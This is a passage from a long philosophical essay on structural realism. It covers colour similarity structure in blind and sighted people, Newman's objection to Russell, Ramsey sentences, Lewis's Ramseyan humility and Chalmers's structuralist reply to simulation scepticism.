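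Later studies also found that blind people's knowledge of colour has gaps. In *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, a study at Johns Hopkins University, 20 blind and 15 sighted adults rated how natural it sounds to call one object redder than another. Both groups found it most natural for two red objects and least natural for objects of dissimilar colours. Medical Xpress (2021) describes research in which blind people did not always agree with sighted people that bananas are yellow, but gave similar judgements of how likely two bananas are to be the same colour. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants could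 name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they did not use colour to sort them.

A blind person can therefore know much of the pattern of colour similarities without having the usual sensations, so it is hard to hold that the two are inseparable. But blind people learn the pattern from people who can see, so it doesn't follow that anyone could have discovered it without colour vision. They also can't work out from the pattern which things have which colour. Marmor expected that a person born blind who suddenly gained sight would be unable to point to red things, however well they could rank colour names by similarity.

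### Matching colours without labels

Two people who see colours might also share the pattern of similarities without sharing the sensations. To compare their judgements, researchers usually assume that one person's red corresponds to the other's. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my “red” your “red”?*, dropped this assumption and tried to recover the correspondence from the similarity judgements alone.

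The researchers collected judgements about 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with colour blindness, most of whom probably had trouble telling red from green. The colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and nobody judged more than 162 of them, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time and compared one group with another.

Let Dᵢⱼ be the difference that the first group sees between colours i and j, and D′ₖₗ the difference that the second group sees between k and l. The method looks for weights Γᵢₖ, which state how strongly colour i in the first group corresponds to colour k in the second, that minimise

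Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ.

The sum is small when matched pairs have similar differences. The researchers used the identities of the colours only afterwards, to see how many matches were correct. They repeated the procedure for 20 random pairs of groups:

| Groups compared | Correct colour was the best match | Correct colour was among the best five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
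| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The matching could have failed even between people with the same kind of vision. If four colours lay at equal distances around a circle, we could rotate or flip the circle in eight ways without changing any distance, and only one of the eight would match every colour with itself. The space of 93 colours must be uneven enough for most colours to be identifiable by their distances to the others.

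Russell thought that two people could never discover that their sensations of red and green were swapped. The unevenness of colour space suggests that they could discover some such swaps. If someone's colours were reversed across the whole colour circle, the distances between them would no longer match other people's, unless the space were symmetrical under that reversal.

Two people could still have completely different sensations arranged in the same pattern. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen argues that if two people share a structure but see red differently, they must see every other colour differently too. Comparing their structures would not reveal the difference. Kawakita and colleagues agree that matching structures are necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences, and mention that the colour similarities of large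 language models can also match those of people.

Pooling answers also limits the result. Each group was a random sample from the same population, so agreement between two groups shows that their averages are stable but does not show that any two members see alike. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that they would need more than 4,000 judgements from each person to compare individuals. Zimnicki and Rogers, in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, built a separate space for each participant from judgements of 58 colours to look for differences between people that averaging hides.

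The same method also suggests that language carries less detail than vision. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compared how similar materials looked with how similar people's descriptions of them were. The two patterns agreed on broad categories but not on individual items. This fits the finding that blind people, who depend on descriptions, know the arrangement of colours less exactly than sighted people.

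### Whether a measurement is only another percept

All these findings are still open to the objection from Prakash and colleagues that scientists read their instruments with their own senses, so the law of loudness relates only two kinds of observation. They add that the concepts scientists use to describe their readings also come from perception or simply extend it.

One reply is that independent instruments agree on the order of intensities. A microphone converts sound pressure into voltage, as Simon Fraser University's *Intensity and Loudness* explains, and it needs no listener. A deaf person can rank the sounds by reading the voltage on a dial or feeling the position of a pointer. Another device might measure how far each sound moves a thin membrane by bouncing light off it. If the order came only from human hearing, we would have no reason to expect these methods to give the same one.

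Hoffman and his colleagues argue that natural selection tuned our senses to fitness, but it did not tune microphones, so the agreement is also hard to dismiss on evolutionary grounds. They could answer that people build and adjust instruments, and keep the ones whose readings make sense to them. That would explain why instruments agree on the cases people used to adjust them, but not why they go on agreeing about new cases, or why they often agree with each other against the senses. For example, two spectrometers will measure the same difference between the spectra of two metamers, which look identical to us.

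A more serious answer is that dials, pointers and membranes are all objects in space, so on the interface theory they are icons on the same desktop. Two programs can show a file in the same folder even though the computer contains no folders in the ordinary sense. Their agreement rules out a fault in one program, but the folder could still be a feature of the display they share. Similarly, agreement among instruments cannot show that the cause of a sound is really a vibration of air in space.

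It does not have to show this to support the claim about structure. The programs agree because the computer's directory determines what both display. Similarly, the best explanation of why the instruments agree is that they respond to the same differences in the world. Helmholtz and Russell relied on this kind of inference, which can make a common cause probable without proving it.

It is harder to establish that the cause also has the same order as the readings. As with Russell's three notes, calling one state "greater" because its readings are higher would only restate the order of the readings. To conclude that the states themselves are ordered, we again need something like his postulate that cause and effect have similar structures. When very different instruments give the same order for the intensity of sounds, the postulate becomes more plausible in that case, because one order in the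 cause then accounts for all the readings, but we still have to assume it.

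## Newman's objection that structure alone is almost no knowledge

In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Newman argued that a person who knew only the structure of the outer world would know almost nothing about it, even if we grant Russell's postulate that causes have a structure similar to that of the percepts they produce. On the structure-only view, we know that the world has a certain structure W under some relation R, but nothing about R except that it exists. Newman pointed out that any collection of things has the structure W under some relation, provided it contains the right number of things.

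### Any structure fits any set of the right size

Newman explained structure with a map of acquaintances, in which each person is a dot and a line joins any two people who know each other. In one of his examples, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but the other two pairs have never met. The map of this group is a ring of four dots.

We can pair each of four spoons from a drawer with a different dot and call two spoons "linked" whenever a line joins their dots. The spoons then form a ring under the relation "linked", although nobody has arranged them. Russell had to accept that "linked" is a relation, because he defined a relation as the set of all pairs that meet some condition, and being on a given list of pairs is such a condition.

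The same method works for any structure. Let U be a set of dots with a relation R, let V be any set with the same number of members, and let f pair the members of V one-to-one with those of U. Define a relation R′ on V by

x R′ y exactly when f(x) R f(y).

Then f is an isomorphism by definition, so V has the same structure under R′ as U has under R. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, gives a proof that also covers the case where V has more members than U, in which case some part of V has the structure.

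Counting the possibilities shows how little the claim rules out. Four things form 16 ordered pairs, including each thing paired with itself, and a relation can hold or fail for each pair. That makes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, relations. If we count relations that differ only in which thing occupies which place as the same, 3,044 structures remain. Any four things have every one of these structures under some relation. Learning that "some relation" among four people forms a ring therefore tells us only that there are four people, whereas learning that acquaintance forms a ring rules out the other 3,043 structures.

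Russell's three notes illustrate the problem. He inferred that their stimuli form a series, ordered by some character that corresponds to pitch. But any three things can be ordered in six ways, and each ordering is a relation. If we know nothing more about the character, we know only that there are three stimuli.

Newman also discussed whether matter consists of atoms, which he regarded as a real question about structure, to be answered by evidence. The London Underground "consists of atoms" in his sense, because we can describe it well by drawing the passages of each station separately and then a map on which each station is a single dot. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, stress that the structure-only view turns this into a question only about how many things there are, because any large enough collection can be grouped in this way under some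 relation.

### Real relations and important ones

Newman anticipated the obvious reply that "linked" is not a real relation among spoons. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it does hold between, as when it is defined by a list of pairs. Russell might then claim that a real relation gives the world its structure.

Newman's answer uses four objects named a, α, β and γ. The structure he wants joins a to each of the other three, and joins no other pair. The relation "x is a, and y is α, β or γ" produces this structure but is fictitious. However, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" joins the same objects, since a is a Latin letter and the others are Greek. It isn't fictitious, because there is more to it than a list. (Strictly, the list runs only from a to the others, while the relation between alphabets runs both ways. "x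 has a Latin name and y has a Greek one" gets the direction right.)

Unperceived events have no names, but Newman's opponent claims to know one structure of the world already, and so can draw a map of it and name each event after its dot. This step is less secure if the map is symmetrical. In a ring of four dots, any event could go with any dot, so the map doesn't determine which event has which name. Demopoulos and Friedman generalise the argument, though they too assume some way of identifying the events. If a real relation, such as acquaintance, has the required structure among four people, we can pair four events with those people. Two events are then related if they are paired with people who know each other, and this relation isn't fictitious either. Requiring a real relation therefore doesn't make the claim about structure any harder to satisfy.

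These relations are trivial, as Newman admitted, so Russell would have to claim that an important relation has the structure. Russell had used the word "important" differently, to distinguish the physical interpretation of geometry from mathematical ones that treat points as sets of numbers. Newman accepted this distinction, because only the physical interpretation involves our percepts. But when we compare relations among unperceived events, we know only the pattern in which each holds, and they all share that pattern. Importance would then have to be a basic quality of the world that nobody could analyse, which Newman called absurd.

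Newman added that even with a workable distinction between important and trivial relations, Russell would still need evidence that some structures are not produced by any important relation. He thought that our experience of collections whose members we know well suggests the opposite.

### Newman's repair and Russell's reply

Newman concluded that to know more about unperceived events than that they exist, we must directly understand at least one relation between them. He suggested causal proximity, which holds between two events that overlap or happen near each other in space and time. If we understand this relation, the claim that events have the structure W under it is informative because it could be false.

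This repair raises two problems. We presumably learn what proximity is from percepts that occur close together, and then have to extend the concept to the inside of an atom. Newman also thought that once Russell allowed direct knowledge of one relation, critics could ask why we should not know other non-structural properties directly too.

Newman soon expressed doubts about causal proximity itself. In a letter of May 1928, printed in *Logic, Topology and Physics* (Grattan-Guinness 2012), he told Russell that its meaning was not certain enough without further examination. He felt that he directly grasped what it means for unperceived things to happen one after another, but he traced the idea of spatial distance to qualities of his percepts. Helmholtz had made a similar exception for order in time. Newman did not know whether succession alone was "sufficient to make a world".

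Russell had written to Newman on 24 April, accepting that his statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial". He was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed this himself. He had always assumed, he said, a relation he called co-punctuality, which holds among events that share a common region. He thought we could perceive it among percepts, and that it might also hold between percepts and unperceived events. This is close to Newman's repair but uses a different relation. Russell admitted that he had not worked out how far it would protect him, or how much it would weaken the rest of his theory.

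Scholars disagree about Russell's remark in the letter that a claim about the number of events is less trivial than it seems if that number is finite. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a "not" is missing before "finite". He thinks Russell was considering well-ordered events, which stand in a line such that any selection of them has a first member. If five events are well-ordered, the line has only one possible structure, so their number settles it. The number doesn't settle the structure if there are infinitely many events. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on form a line with no last member, but if we move 1 behind all the others, the same numbers form a line that has one. On this reading, Russell thought that the objection fails in an infinite world.

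Landini reports that the typed original, which Russell corrected by hand, shows no sign of a missing word, though he believes the sentence can bear his meaning without it. But an infinite world doesn't escape the objection. The same numbers can be arranged in either kind of line, so some relation always produces each. The sentence also makes sense as printed, because finding that the world contains only finitely many events would be a substantial discovery.

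Landini maintains that Russell never gave up his structural view. Landini says Russell assumed only that events and percepts are correlated, so that different percepts have different causes. This assumption seems too weak to answer Newman because, as with the three notes, a difference between causes doesn't put them in any order. We would also still need to understand causation as more than a pattern of pairs.

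Russell's later book *Human Knowledge* (1948) fits Newman's repair better. Grattan-Guinness quotes him as holding there that a claim about the geometry of space-time has substantial empirical content only if the relation that orders events comes from experience. Russell suggested contiguity or compresence, as we know them in sensation. Pashby (2015), in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, thinks Russell could have given this answer in 1927, because he already held that we perceive some relations. On this reading, Newman had found an ambiguity in the theory rather than a fatal flaw. Pashby's solution takes relations "in intension", as more than lists of the pairs they join.

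Perceived relations do help answer Newman's objection. A listener who hears one note before another knows what "before" means, and can claim that the stimuli also occurred one before the other. This claim might be false, as when sounds from a near and a distant source arrive in the wrong order. But it assumes that a relation the listener knows from percepts also holds between events that nobody perceives. Demopoulos and Friedman object that Russell never explained how we could know this. His 1927 theory did not allow acquaintance with such a relation, and admitting one after the theory was in difficulty looks artificial.

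### Ramsey sentences

Many structural realists now apply the structure-only view to scientific theories instead of percepts. They usually state it with Ramsey sentences, a device named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The first step is to divide a theory's vocabulary into observational terms, O₁ to Oₙ, for things we can observe, and theoretical terms, T₁ to Tₘ, for things we cannot. If we write the theory as

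θ(O₁, …, Oₙ; T₁, …, Tₘ),

its Ramsey sentence is

∃X₁ … ∃Xₘ θ(O₁, …, Oₙ; X₁, …, Xₘ).

Variables replace the theoretical terms, and "∃X" means "there is some property or relation X such that". The observational terms stay as they were.

A very small theory might consist of two claims, that every rubbed rod is charged and that every charged rod attracts paper. If "charged" is its only theoretical term, its Ramsey sentence is that there is some property X such that every rubbed rod has X and every rod with X attracts paper. A structural realist can accept this without knowing what charge is like in itself.

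But suppose we have observed only that every rubbed rod attracts paper. Then being rubbed is such a property, so the Ramsey sentence is true whether or not rods have any hidden property, and it adds nothing to what we observed.

Demopoulos and Friedman argue that this holds in general. If a theory is consistent and has only true observational consequences, and the world contains the right number of things, then its Ramsey sentence follows by set theory or second-order logic, which allows us to speak of "some property". Russell's realism then collapses into phenomenalism, or something very close to it, because any two theories with the same observational consequences are equally true.

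A Ramsey sentence isn't quite as empty as the claim Newman attacked. The rod sentence would be false if a rubbed rod failed to attract paper, so it does more than count objects. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) lists as a common confusion the idea that Newman reduced Ramsey sentences to claims about number. A follow-up post, *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II* (2013), concedes that the argument isn't completely tight, since one can question how it formalises theories and what counts as "empirically adequate". But beyond the number of things, a Ramsey sentence gives us knowledge only of what we can observe, and structural realists hoped to know something about what we can't observe as well.

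### Natural relations

The rod example relies on a property that nobody would mistake for charge. One way to exclude such substitutes is to require that X be a natural property, which for the philosopher David Lewis is one that marks a genuine similarity among things. Having a certain mass is a good candidate, whereas being either a spoon or a thunderstorm is not.

Lewis's reply was to an argument by Hilary Putnam, who tried to show that almost any consistent theory comes out true if we choose suitable referents for its words. Demopoulos and Friedman point out how closely this resembles Newman's argument. Lewis answered that a correct interpretation must assign natural properties to the words, not just any that make the theory true. (It is disputed whether he really believed the theory of meaning behind this reply. Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, denies that it was ever his considered view,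 against Janssen-Lauret and MacBride.)

A structural realist can borrow the distinction and claim that some natural relation gives the world the structure W. Logic doesn't guarantee this, because the relations we can construct by pairing things with dots are mostly not natural. Newman also demands evidence that there are some structures none of the favoured relations has, and this demand is easier to meet if natural relations are few. If only one natural two-place relation held among four events, it would have one of the 3,044 possible structures.

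Appealing to natural relations requires a basic distinction of the kind that Newman called absurd. Rudolf Carnap had tried something similar in 1928. He wanted to define scientific concepts by their structure alone, but saw that too many relations would fit the definitions. He therefore restricted the relations to "founded" ones, roughly those that are natural and that we can experience, and proposed to treat foundedness as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman and find it absurd to regard the result as pure logic. Their criticism has less force against Lewis, who took naturalness to be a feature of the world. But someone who relies on naturalness can no longer claim to know only structure, even if they don't know which natural relation is involved.

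Melia and Saatsi tried to avoid restricting which properties and relations count. They proposed adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the Ramsey sentence, so that it would concern laws and not just what happens to be the case. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that this works only if one also restricts the properties and relations, a step they had rejected.

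Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, return to founded relations but interpret them through how scientists apply a theory. Physicists and biologists specify what their theories are about, such as particles or genes, so a collection of other things can't satisfy a theory just by being the right size. Bueno and Meier accept that this means giving up pure structuralism. They cite French and Saatsi, who say that no purely structural view of theories has ever really existed. That may be true of today's structural realists, but Russell wrote as if he held such a view.

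### Whether the claim was ever trivial

Votsis defends Russell more directly. He agrees that it is uninformative to claim only that some relation has a certain structure, but he denies that a result must be unimportant because we could also have derived it without experience. We can work out that 133 + 123 = 256 by arithmetic alone, but someone who reaches 256 by counting two collections of 133 and 123 objects also learns something about those objects.

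The example doesn't help much against Newman. Counting adds only the number of objects to what the person could learn from arithmetic, and Newman always allowed that we could discover this number. Bueno and Meier quote Peter Ainsworth's further point that "eggs is eggs" would not become an important truth if someone had discovered it by experience. Bueno and Meier reply that, unlike "eggs is eggs", the structures scientists discover depend on how the world is.

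Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different claims. Suppose scientists find that some observable quantities form a ring and infer that the hidden causes do too. If they mean only that the causes form a ring under some relation, the claim would have been as true if they had observed a star. If they mean that the relation responsible for the observed ring is ring-shaped, the claim depends on the evidence and might be wrong. Votsis needs this stronger claim, and he reaches it by inferring that relations among observable things share their structure with the corresponding relations among unobservable ones. But "corresponding" then has to mean more than "having the same structure".

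Votsis also argues that nobody can know more than structure. He draws on W. V. Quine, who held that we can say what a theory refers to only by using another theory, whose own references are open to the same question. If so, no one can single out the relations in the world, and we have to accept several interpretations. This would put structural realists and their opponents in the same position, but it would not show that either side knows much.

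Champagne (2012), in *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited*, suggests preferring whichever structure came first. Scientists gather observations in a certain order and build a theory from them, and a philosopher can construct duplicates only afterwards, by reshuffling that theory. He compares this to two athletes who both throw a shot exactly 25 metres, of whom only the first sets the record. This is a sensible reason to ignore a copy that explains nothing new. But it concerns the history of our theories, and Newman asked what we can learn from a theory about events that nobody has observed. Even the first theory could leave its hidden relation wholly unspecified.

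Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only what remains of a theory after we replace every non-logical term with "some property" or "some relation", and our knowledge reduces to the number of objects. On the second, we know the structure of the relations between objects, but not which objects are which. Lutz considers this second kind of knowledge far from trivial, and thinks that on this reading Newman's objection is just a statement of what structural realists believe.

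In the example of the four acquaintances, Lutz's distinction is between knowing that some relation forms a ring and knowing that acquaintance forms one, without knowing who is acquainted with whom. The second is substantial knowledge, but only because we have already specified the relation. The distinction therefore shows what a structural realist should claim, but it doesn't explain how a perceiver who has only percepts could pick out a relation among the causes of those percepts.

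### What a structure-only view has to add

Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, notes a common complaint that replies to Newman "give up the spirit" of structural realism. He proposes to answer the objection with one of the usual arguments for structural realism, the no-miracles argument, which says that the success of science would be a miracle if our theories were not at least partly right about what we cannot observe. This gives structural realists a reason to reject the empty version of their claim. If rubbed rods attract paper, it follows that they have some property shared only by rods that attract paper, so having such a property can't explain why they attract it. A property that explains the attraction has to make a difference to what the rods do.

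A defender of the structure-only view therefore needs at least one idea that isn't purely structural. They can name a relation we understand, such as succession in time, or require that the unknown relation be natural or help cause our percepts. They concede less by requiring a natural relation than by naming one, because we need not know which relation it is.

The loudness of tones shows why the difference matters. The sounds reaching the ear can trivially be ordered to match their loudness, because we can define the order by the loudness each sound produces. It is a real question, though, whether a single natural quantity in the air rises whenever loudness does. Sound pressure does not always do so, because loudness also depends on frequency. To look for a better candidate, we must understand what it means for a quantity to be natural and to affect a listener, but we need not know what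 that quantity is like in itself.

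## Whether a hidden nature remains once structure is known

Newman's objection forced defenders of the structure-only view to add something to bare structure, such as causation or natural relations. Even if they do so, and we can discover how outer causes affect one another and us, we can still ask what those causes are like in themselves. Holder, in *The Structure of an Unknowable System*, describes structuralism as a middle way that agrees with antirealists that we may never know a system's nature, and with realists that we can know its structure. But this leaves open whether the system has any nature beyond its structure.

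### Why effects might not reveal natures

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant held that we have no knowledge of things in themselves. Readers often take this as a kind of idealism. Rae Langton's *Reply to Lorne Falkenstein* (2011) explains that her book *Kantian Humility* instead takes Kant to mean that we cannot know the intrinsic aspects of reality.

In her lecture notes, *The Path to Kantian Humility*, Langton attributes three theses to Kant. The first is that things in themselves are substances with intrinsic properties, while phenomena, or things as we know them, are relational properties. The second, "Receptivity", is that we can know a thing only in so far as it affects us. The third, "Humility", is that we are ignorant of the intrinsic properties of substances.

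Humility doesn't follow from Receptivity alone. A footprint is only an effect of a boot, yet it shows the shape of the sole. Langton therefore adds the premise that a thing's relational properties don't reduce to its intrinsic ones. If so, a thing could have had the same intrinsic properties but different powers to affect us, so its effects don't show what it is like in itself. The footprint is consistent with this, because the shape of the sole consists in how its parts lie relative to one another. The print reveals nothing about those parts beyond their arrangement and their power to press into mud.

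Even with this premise, the argument is incomplete. Smoke could in principle occur without fire, but people who have often seen the two together can infer one from the other. To rule out a similar inference to intrinsic properties, Langton also needs the claim that nobody observes such a property except through its effects.

Her critics question the sharp division between intrinsic properties and powers. *Intrinsic natures* (2006) agrees with her that Kant denied that we can know the intrinsic nature of things, but disputes her claim that intrinsic properties are causally inert, both as a reading of Kant and as a view of the world. Shaheen (2013), in *Hegel, Humility, and the Possibility of Intrinsic Properties*, points out that her account is plausible only if her notion of an intrinsic property is coherent. If intrinsic properties have no effects, it is hard to see what reason anyone has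 to believe in them.

### Swapping two properties

David Lewis reached a similar conclusion in "Ramseyan Humility" without giving up the idea that fundamental properties do something. He imagined a true and complete theory of physics, T, containing terms for the fundamental properties. He assumed that the rest of our language, which he called O-language, can express every possible observation. The Ramsey sentence of T replaces the terms for fundamental properties with variables. It makes every successful prediction that T makes, so no evidence could favour T over it. If different properties could have made the Ramsey sentence true, we can never find out which ones actually do.

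A small invented world shows how this could happen. It contains three pellets, a, b and c, and two fundamental properties, P and Q. Physicists there have a theory with two special terms. Any two "charged" pellets drift apart, any "massive" pellet sinks, a and b are charged, and c is massive. Here are two ways in which the theory could be true:

| | Property that makes pellets drift apart | Property that makes pellets sink | Property of a and b | Property of c |
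|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | P | Q | P | Q |
| World 2 | Q | P | Q | P |

In both worlds, a and b drift apart and c sinks. The Ramsey sentence is that there are properties X and Y such that any two pellets with X drift apart, any pellet with Y sinks, a and b have X, and c has Y. It is true in World 1 because X is P and Y is Q, and in World 2 because X is Q and Y is P.

The swap has to change which pellets have P and Q, as well as the laws. If P and Q exchanged powers but each pellet kept its old property, a and b would sink, and anyone watching would notice. In Lewis's full argument, the swap also covers the laws by which things affect eyes and brains, so that everyone's experience stays the same. Russell had imagined a similar exchange of red and green in the perceiver, whereas Lewis exchanges properties among the causes.

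Learning the word "charge" doesn't help. If it means "the property that makes pellets drift apart", people in both worlds are right to call *a* charged, even though they refer to different properties.

The two worlds differ only if there is more to P than what it does. In *Quiddistic Knowledge*, Schaffer (2005) calls this remainder a quiddity, the intrinsic nature that makes a property the same property even in worlds where it has other powers. Lewis accepted that properties could have had other powers, because he thought the laws of nature could have been different.

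It is less clear what Lewis thought we cannot know. Schwarz, in *Lewis's argument for Humility*, calls the argument perhaps the most puzzling Lewis ever gave, and observes that Lewis never quite states his thesis. *Three Arguments For Humility* notes that Lewis seems to argue as a sceptic about evidence, but also relies on principles about meaning. The evidential argument is that everything we observe fits both worlds. A semantic argument would be that we cannot form the thought that a has P and not Q, because we can refer to fundamental properties only by what they do. This problem is easy to miss when we use the letters P and Q, but nobody inside the pellet world could introduce those letters without describing an effect of the property.

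Leuenberger (2010), in *Humility and Constraints on O-Language*, writes that scientific realists see discovering the fundamental properties as one of the aims of science. If Lewis's argument is sound, science can never achieve that aim, even if it discovers every law.

### Whether this is only ordinary scepticism

Schaffer agrees with Lewis that properties have quiddities and could have had different powers, but he denies that this makes us ignorant of their quiddities. He compares Lewis's reasoning to the sceptical argument from dreams that seem just like waking life. He thinks both assume that we don't know which of two possibilities is actual if we can't tell them apart. Anyone who has an answer to the sceptic can therefore use it against Lewis.

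Some philosophers reject the hypotheses that we are dreaming or deceived by a demon because ordinary objects explain our experience better. Schaffer suggests that swapped properties are likewise a worse explanation, because they are more complex, less conservative or inferior in some other way. This is true of some swaps. If P made pellets drift apart on weekdays and Q did so at weekends, the laws would be needlessly complicated. But World 2 has as many properties and laws as World 1, in exactly the same pattern, so neither is the simpler explanation.

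Schaffer's other replies don't require one world to explain more than the other. A direct realist can claim that we perceive quiddities, for example that someone who puts a finger in an electric socket perceives charge. Others hold that we can ignore irrelevant possibilities. A person can know where she parked her car without ruling out that she is a brain in a vat to which a computer supplies false experiences. Similarly, a physicist may know that an electron has charge without ruling out a swap.

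These replies may well show that we can have knowledge about the property that is in fact P, but we could have such knowledge without knowing what P is. Suppose a man hears footsteps in the flat above every evening and calls whoever makes them "the walker". He can know that the walker is at home without knowing who the walker is. Likewise, a physicist in the pellet world can know that a pellet is charged without knowing what charge is apart from its effects.

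A similar disagreement concerns what it takes to identify a property. Ann Whittle proposed a more lenient account than Lewis's. *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility* defends his demanding account as at least one legitimate sense of identification. Both accounts can be right, since people use "knowing which" more or less strictly. In the strict sense, Lewis's conclusion survives Schaffer's reply. But this ignorance makes no difference to any prediction, so it is much less worrying than the possibility that there is no lemon on the table.

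### Properties as causal roles

Another way to resist Lewis is to deny that World 2 is a different world. Sydney Shoemaker holds that a property's causal powers make it the property it is. On this view, to be charge is to have the effects of charge in the appropriate circumstances. If P and Q exchange all their powers, we have only exchanged their names. No hidden nature remains once we know everything a property can do.

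Physics cannot settle whether a complete account of powers would leave anything out. Lewis thinks it would and Shoemaker thinks it would not, but their views have the same observable consequences. Science seems to support Shoemaker's view. Schaffer quotes Simon Blackburn, who argued that any improvement in physics will give us only "a better pattern of dispositions and powers", and John Hawthorne, who asked why philosophers should posit distinctions that science never needs. But Lewis could accept that physics describes only powers and still hold that something is left out.

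Schaffer argues against the causal-role view mainly by appealing to what seems possible. We can apparently conceive of like charges attracting, and a badly informed scientist might believe that they do. Shoemaker replies that we are then conceiving of a different property, which Schaffer calls "schmarge". This resembles Saul Kripke's view that water is H₂O and could not have been anything else, so someone who imagines water with a different composition is imagining another liquid that looks like water.

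Schaffer thinks the cases of water and charge differ, because water is identical to H₂O, whereas charge merely obeys a law. He says that without an independent reason to redescribe what we conceive, Shoemaker is like someone who denies that a donkey could talk and insists that we are imagining only a donkey-like animal. But Shoemaker thinks a property is identical to whatever has certain powers, so saying that charge merely obeys a law assumes that he is wrong.

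A theory that identifies a property with its place in the overall pattern of laws faces a clearer difficulty when two properties have the same place. Schaffer takes a case from Hawthorne, which we can illustrate with crystals. Any crystal with property F glows, any crystal with property G glows, and any crystal with both also melts. F and G have the same place in these laws, but they must be two properties, since otherwise every crystal with one of them would melt. The theory cannot say what makes them two.

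On Shoemaker's version, we can count two properties here, because F combines with G, and G with F. But if the laws treat F and G alike, we cannot tell by observation which of them a glowing crystal has. Schaffer concludes that appeals to scepticism support only the stricter theory, which identifies properties with their places in the laws, and on that theory it is hard to count F and G as two.

We also can't learn from the causal-role view which powers things have. Schaffer imagines that charge obeys a different law and that all our evidence to the contrary comes from an enormous practical joke. A defender may say that nothing obeying a different law could be charge, but we would still have to find out whether the thing we measured was charge. The view therefore removes the hidden nature that Lewis believed in but leaves ordinary doubts about structure.

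### Whether experience reveals one nature

Russell treated percepts as late stages of the causal processes that physics describes. If he was right, we know at least one part of the physical world from the inside. Russellian monists develop this idea by arguing that physics describes what matter does, while the qualities of conscious experience, or something closely related to them, belong to what matter is in itself.

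Lewis recognised that a view of this kind could be an exception to his argument. According to Majeed (2016), the exception requires two assumptions. The first is panphenomenalism, the view that all the fundamental properties things actually have are qualia, the felt qualities of experience. The second is that we can know the identity of our qualia just by being acquainted with them. This second assumption resembles Johnston's Revelation but concerns experiences instead of the colours of external objects, so his argument about the surface of a canary doesn't directly refute it.

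Both assumptions are controversial, and even together they probably wouldn't help us learn much about a lemon. Suppose P is the quality someone feels in a certain pain and Q the quality of a certain taste. The person knows both qualities well but may not know which of them makes pellets drift apart. Acquaintance with a quality counts against Lewis only if the person also discovers what role that quality plays in physics. Brain researchers might find which physical state accompanies the pain, but that state involves an enormous number of particles. It would not follow that one simple quality belongs to each electron, or that the electrons in a lemon have the quality the person knows.

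The reply does weaken the general claim that we can know only structure. If a person in pain knows what the pain is like, and this involves more than its causes and effects, that person knows at least one intrinsic nature. Extending that knowledge to outer causes requires the hypothesis that they resemble experiences, and our percepts alone cannot establish this.

### Simulated worlds

David Chalmers uses structure to defend ordinary knowledge against scepticism. In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, he considers the possibility that we have always lived in a computer simulation. A sceptic argues that we cannot rule this out, and that if it is true, we have no hands. Chalmers grants that the first claim may be right, but argues that we would still have hands in a simulation.

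His main argument has two premises:

1. Every physical claim is equivalent to a structural claim.
2. If the structural equivalent of a positive physical claim is true in an ordinary world, it is also true in a simulation that models that world completely.

So any positive physical claim true in the ordinary world is also true in the simulation. A positive claim is roughly one that something exists or has some feature. Chalmers excludes negative claims, such as that nothing exists beyond the universe we observe, because a simulation adds things, such as the computer running it, that the ordinary world may lack.

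The structural claims must contain more than bare structure, or Newman's objection would make them almost empty. Chalmers allows them to include words for laws, causes and natural properties, and basic words such as "part" and "object". They can also mention experience and the speaker. He translates "There is an object with mass two kilograms three meters from me" roughly as

∃x ∃φ ∃ψ (R₁(φ) & R₂(ψ) & φ(x) = 2 & ψ(x, me) = 3).

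Here R₁(φ) means that the quantity φ plays the role of mass, for example by making things hard to accelerate and causing experiences of heaviness. R₂(ψ) means that ψ plays the role of distance. In a complete simulation, quantities in the computer's data affect one another in the corresponding ways and produce the same experiences, so the formula is true.

Chalmers distinguishes a role from its realizer, the property that plays it. He uses this distinction to answer the objection that a simulated thing lacks the real thing's properties. The Empire State Building, for example, has a mass of 331 million kilograms, but a perfect simulation of it might run on circuits weighing a few grams. On his account, when people outside a simulation say "mass", they refer to the property that plays the role of mass in their own surroundings, and nothing inside the computer has 331 million kilograms of that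 property. But if we have always lived in a simulation, our word "mass" has always referred to a quantity in its data, and the building has 331 million kilograms of that quantity.

The word "charge" worked the same way in the pellet worlds, referring to P in one and Q in the other. Lewis emphasised that we cannot know which property is present, whereas Chalmers emphasises that our ordinary beliefs don't depend on which one it is. Chalmers's structuralism leaves open whether the realizers have hidden quiddities.

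Simulations also differ in structure from the worlds they model. A processor carries out every causal interaction, the simulated laws might have exceptions, and a programmer could switch everything off. Chalmers replies that we could discover similar facts about an unsimulated world. Physicists might find that mass depends on something deeper, or that the law of gravity holds only in special conditions, and theologians might be right that God sustains every causal connection. We would still say things have mass. He concludes that claims about what is fundamental may be false in a simulation but that everyday claims about hands and tables are not.

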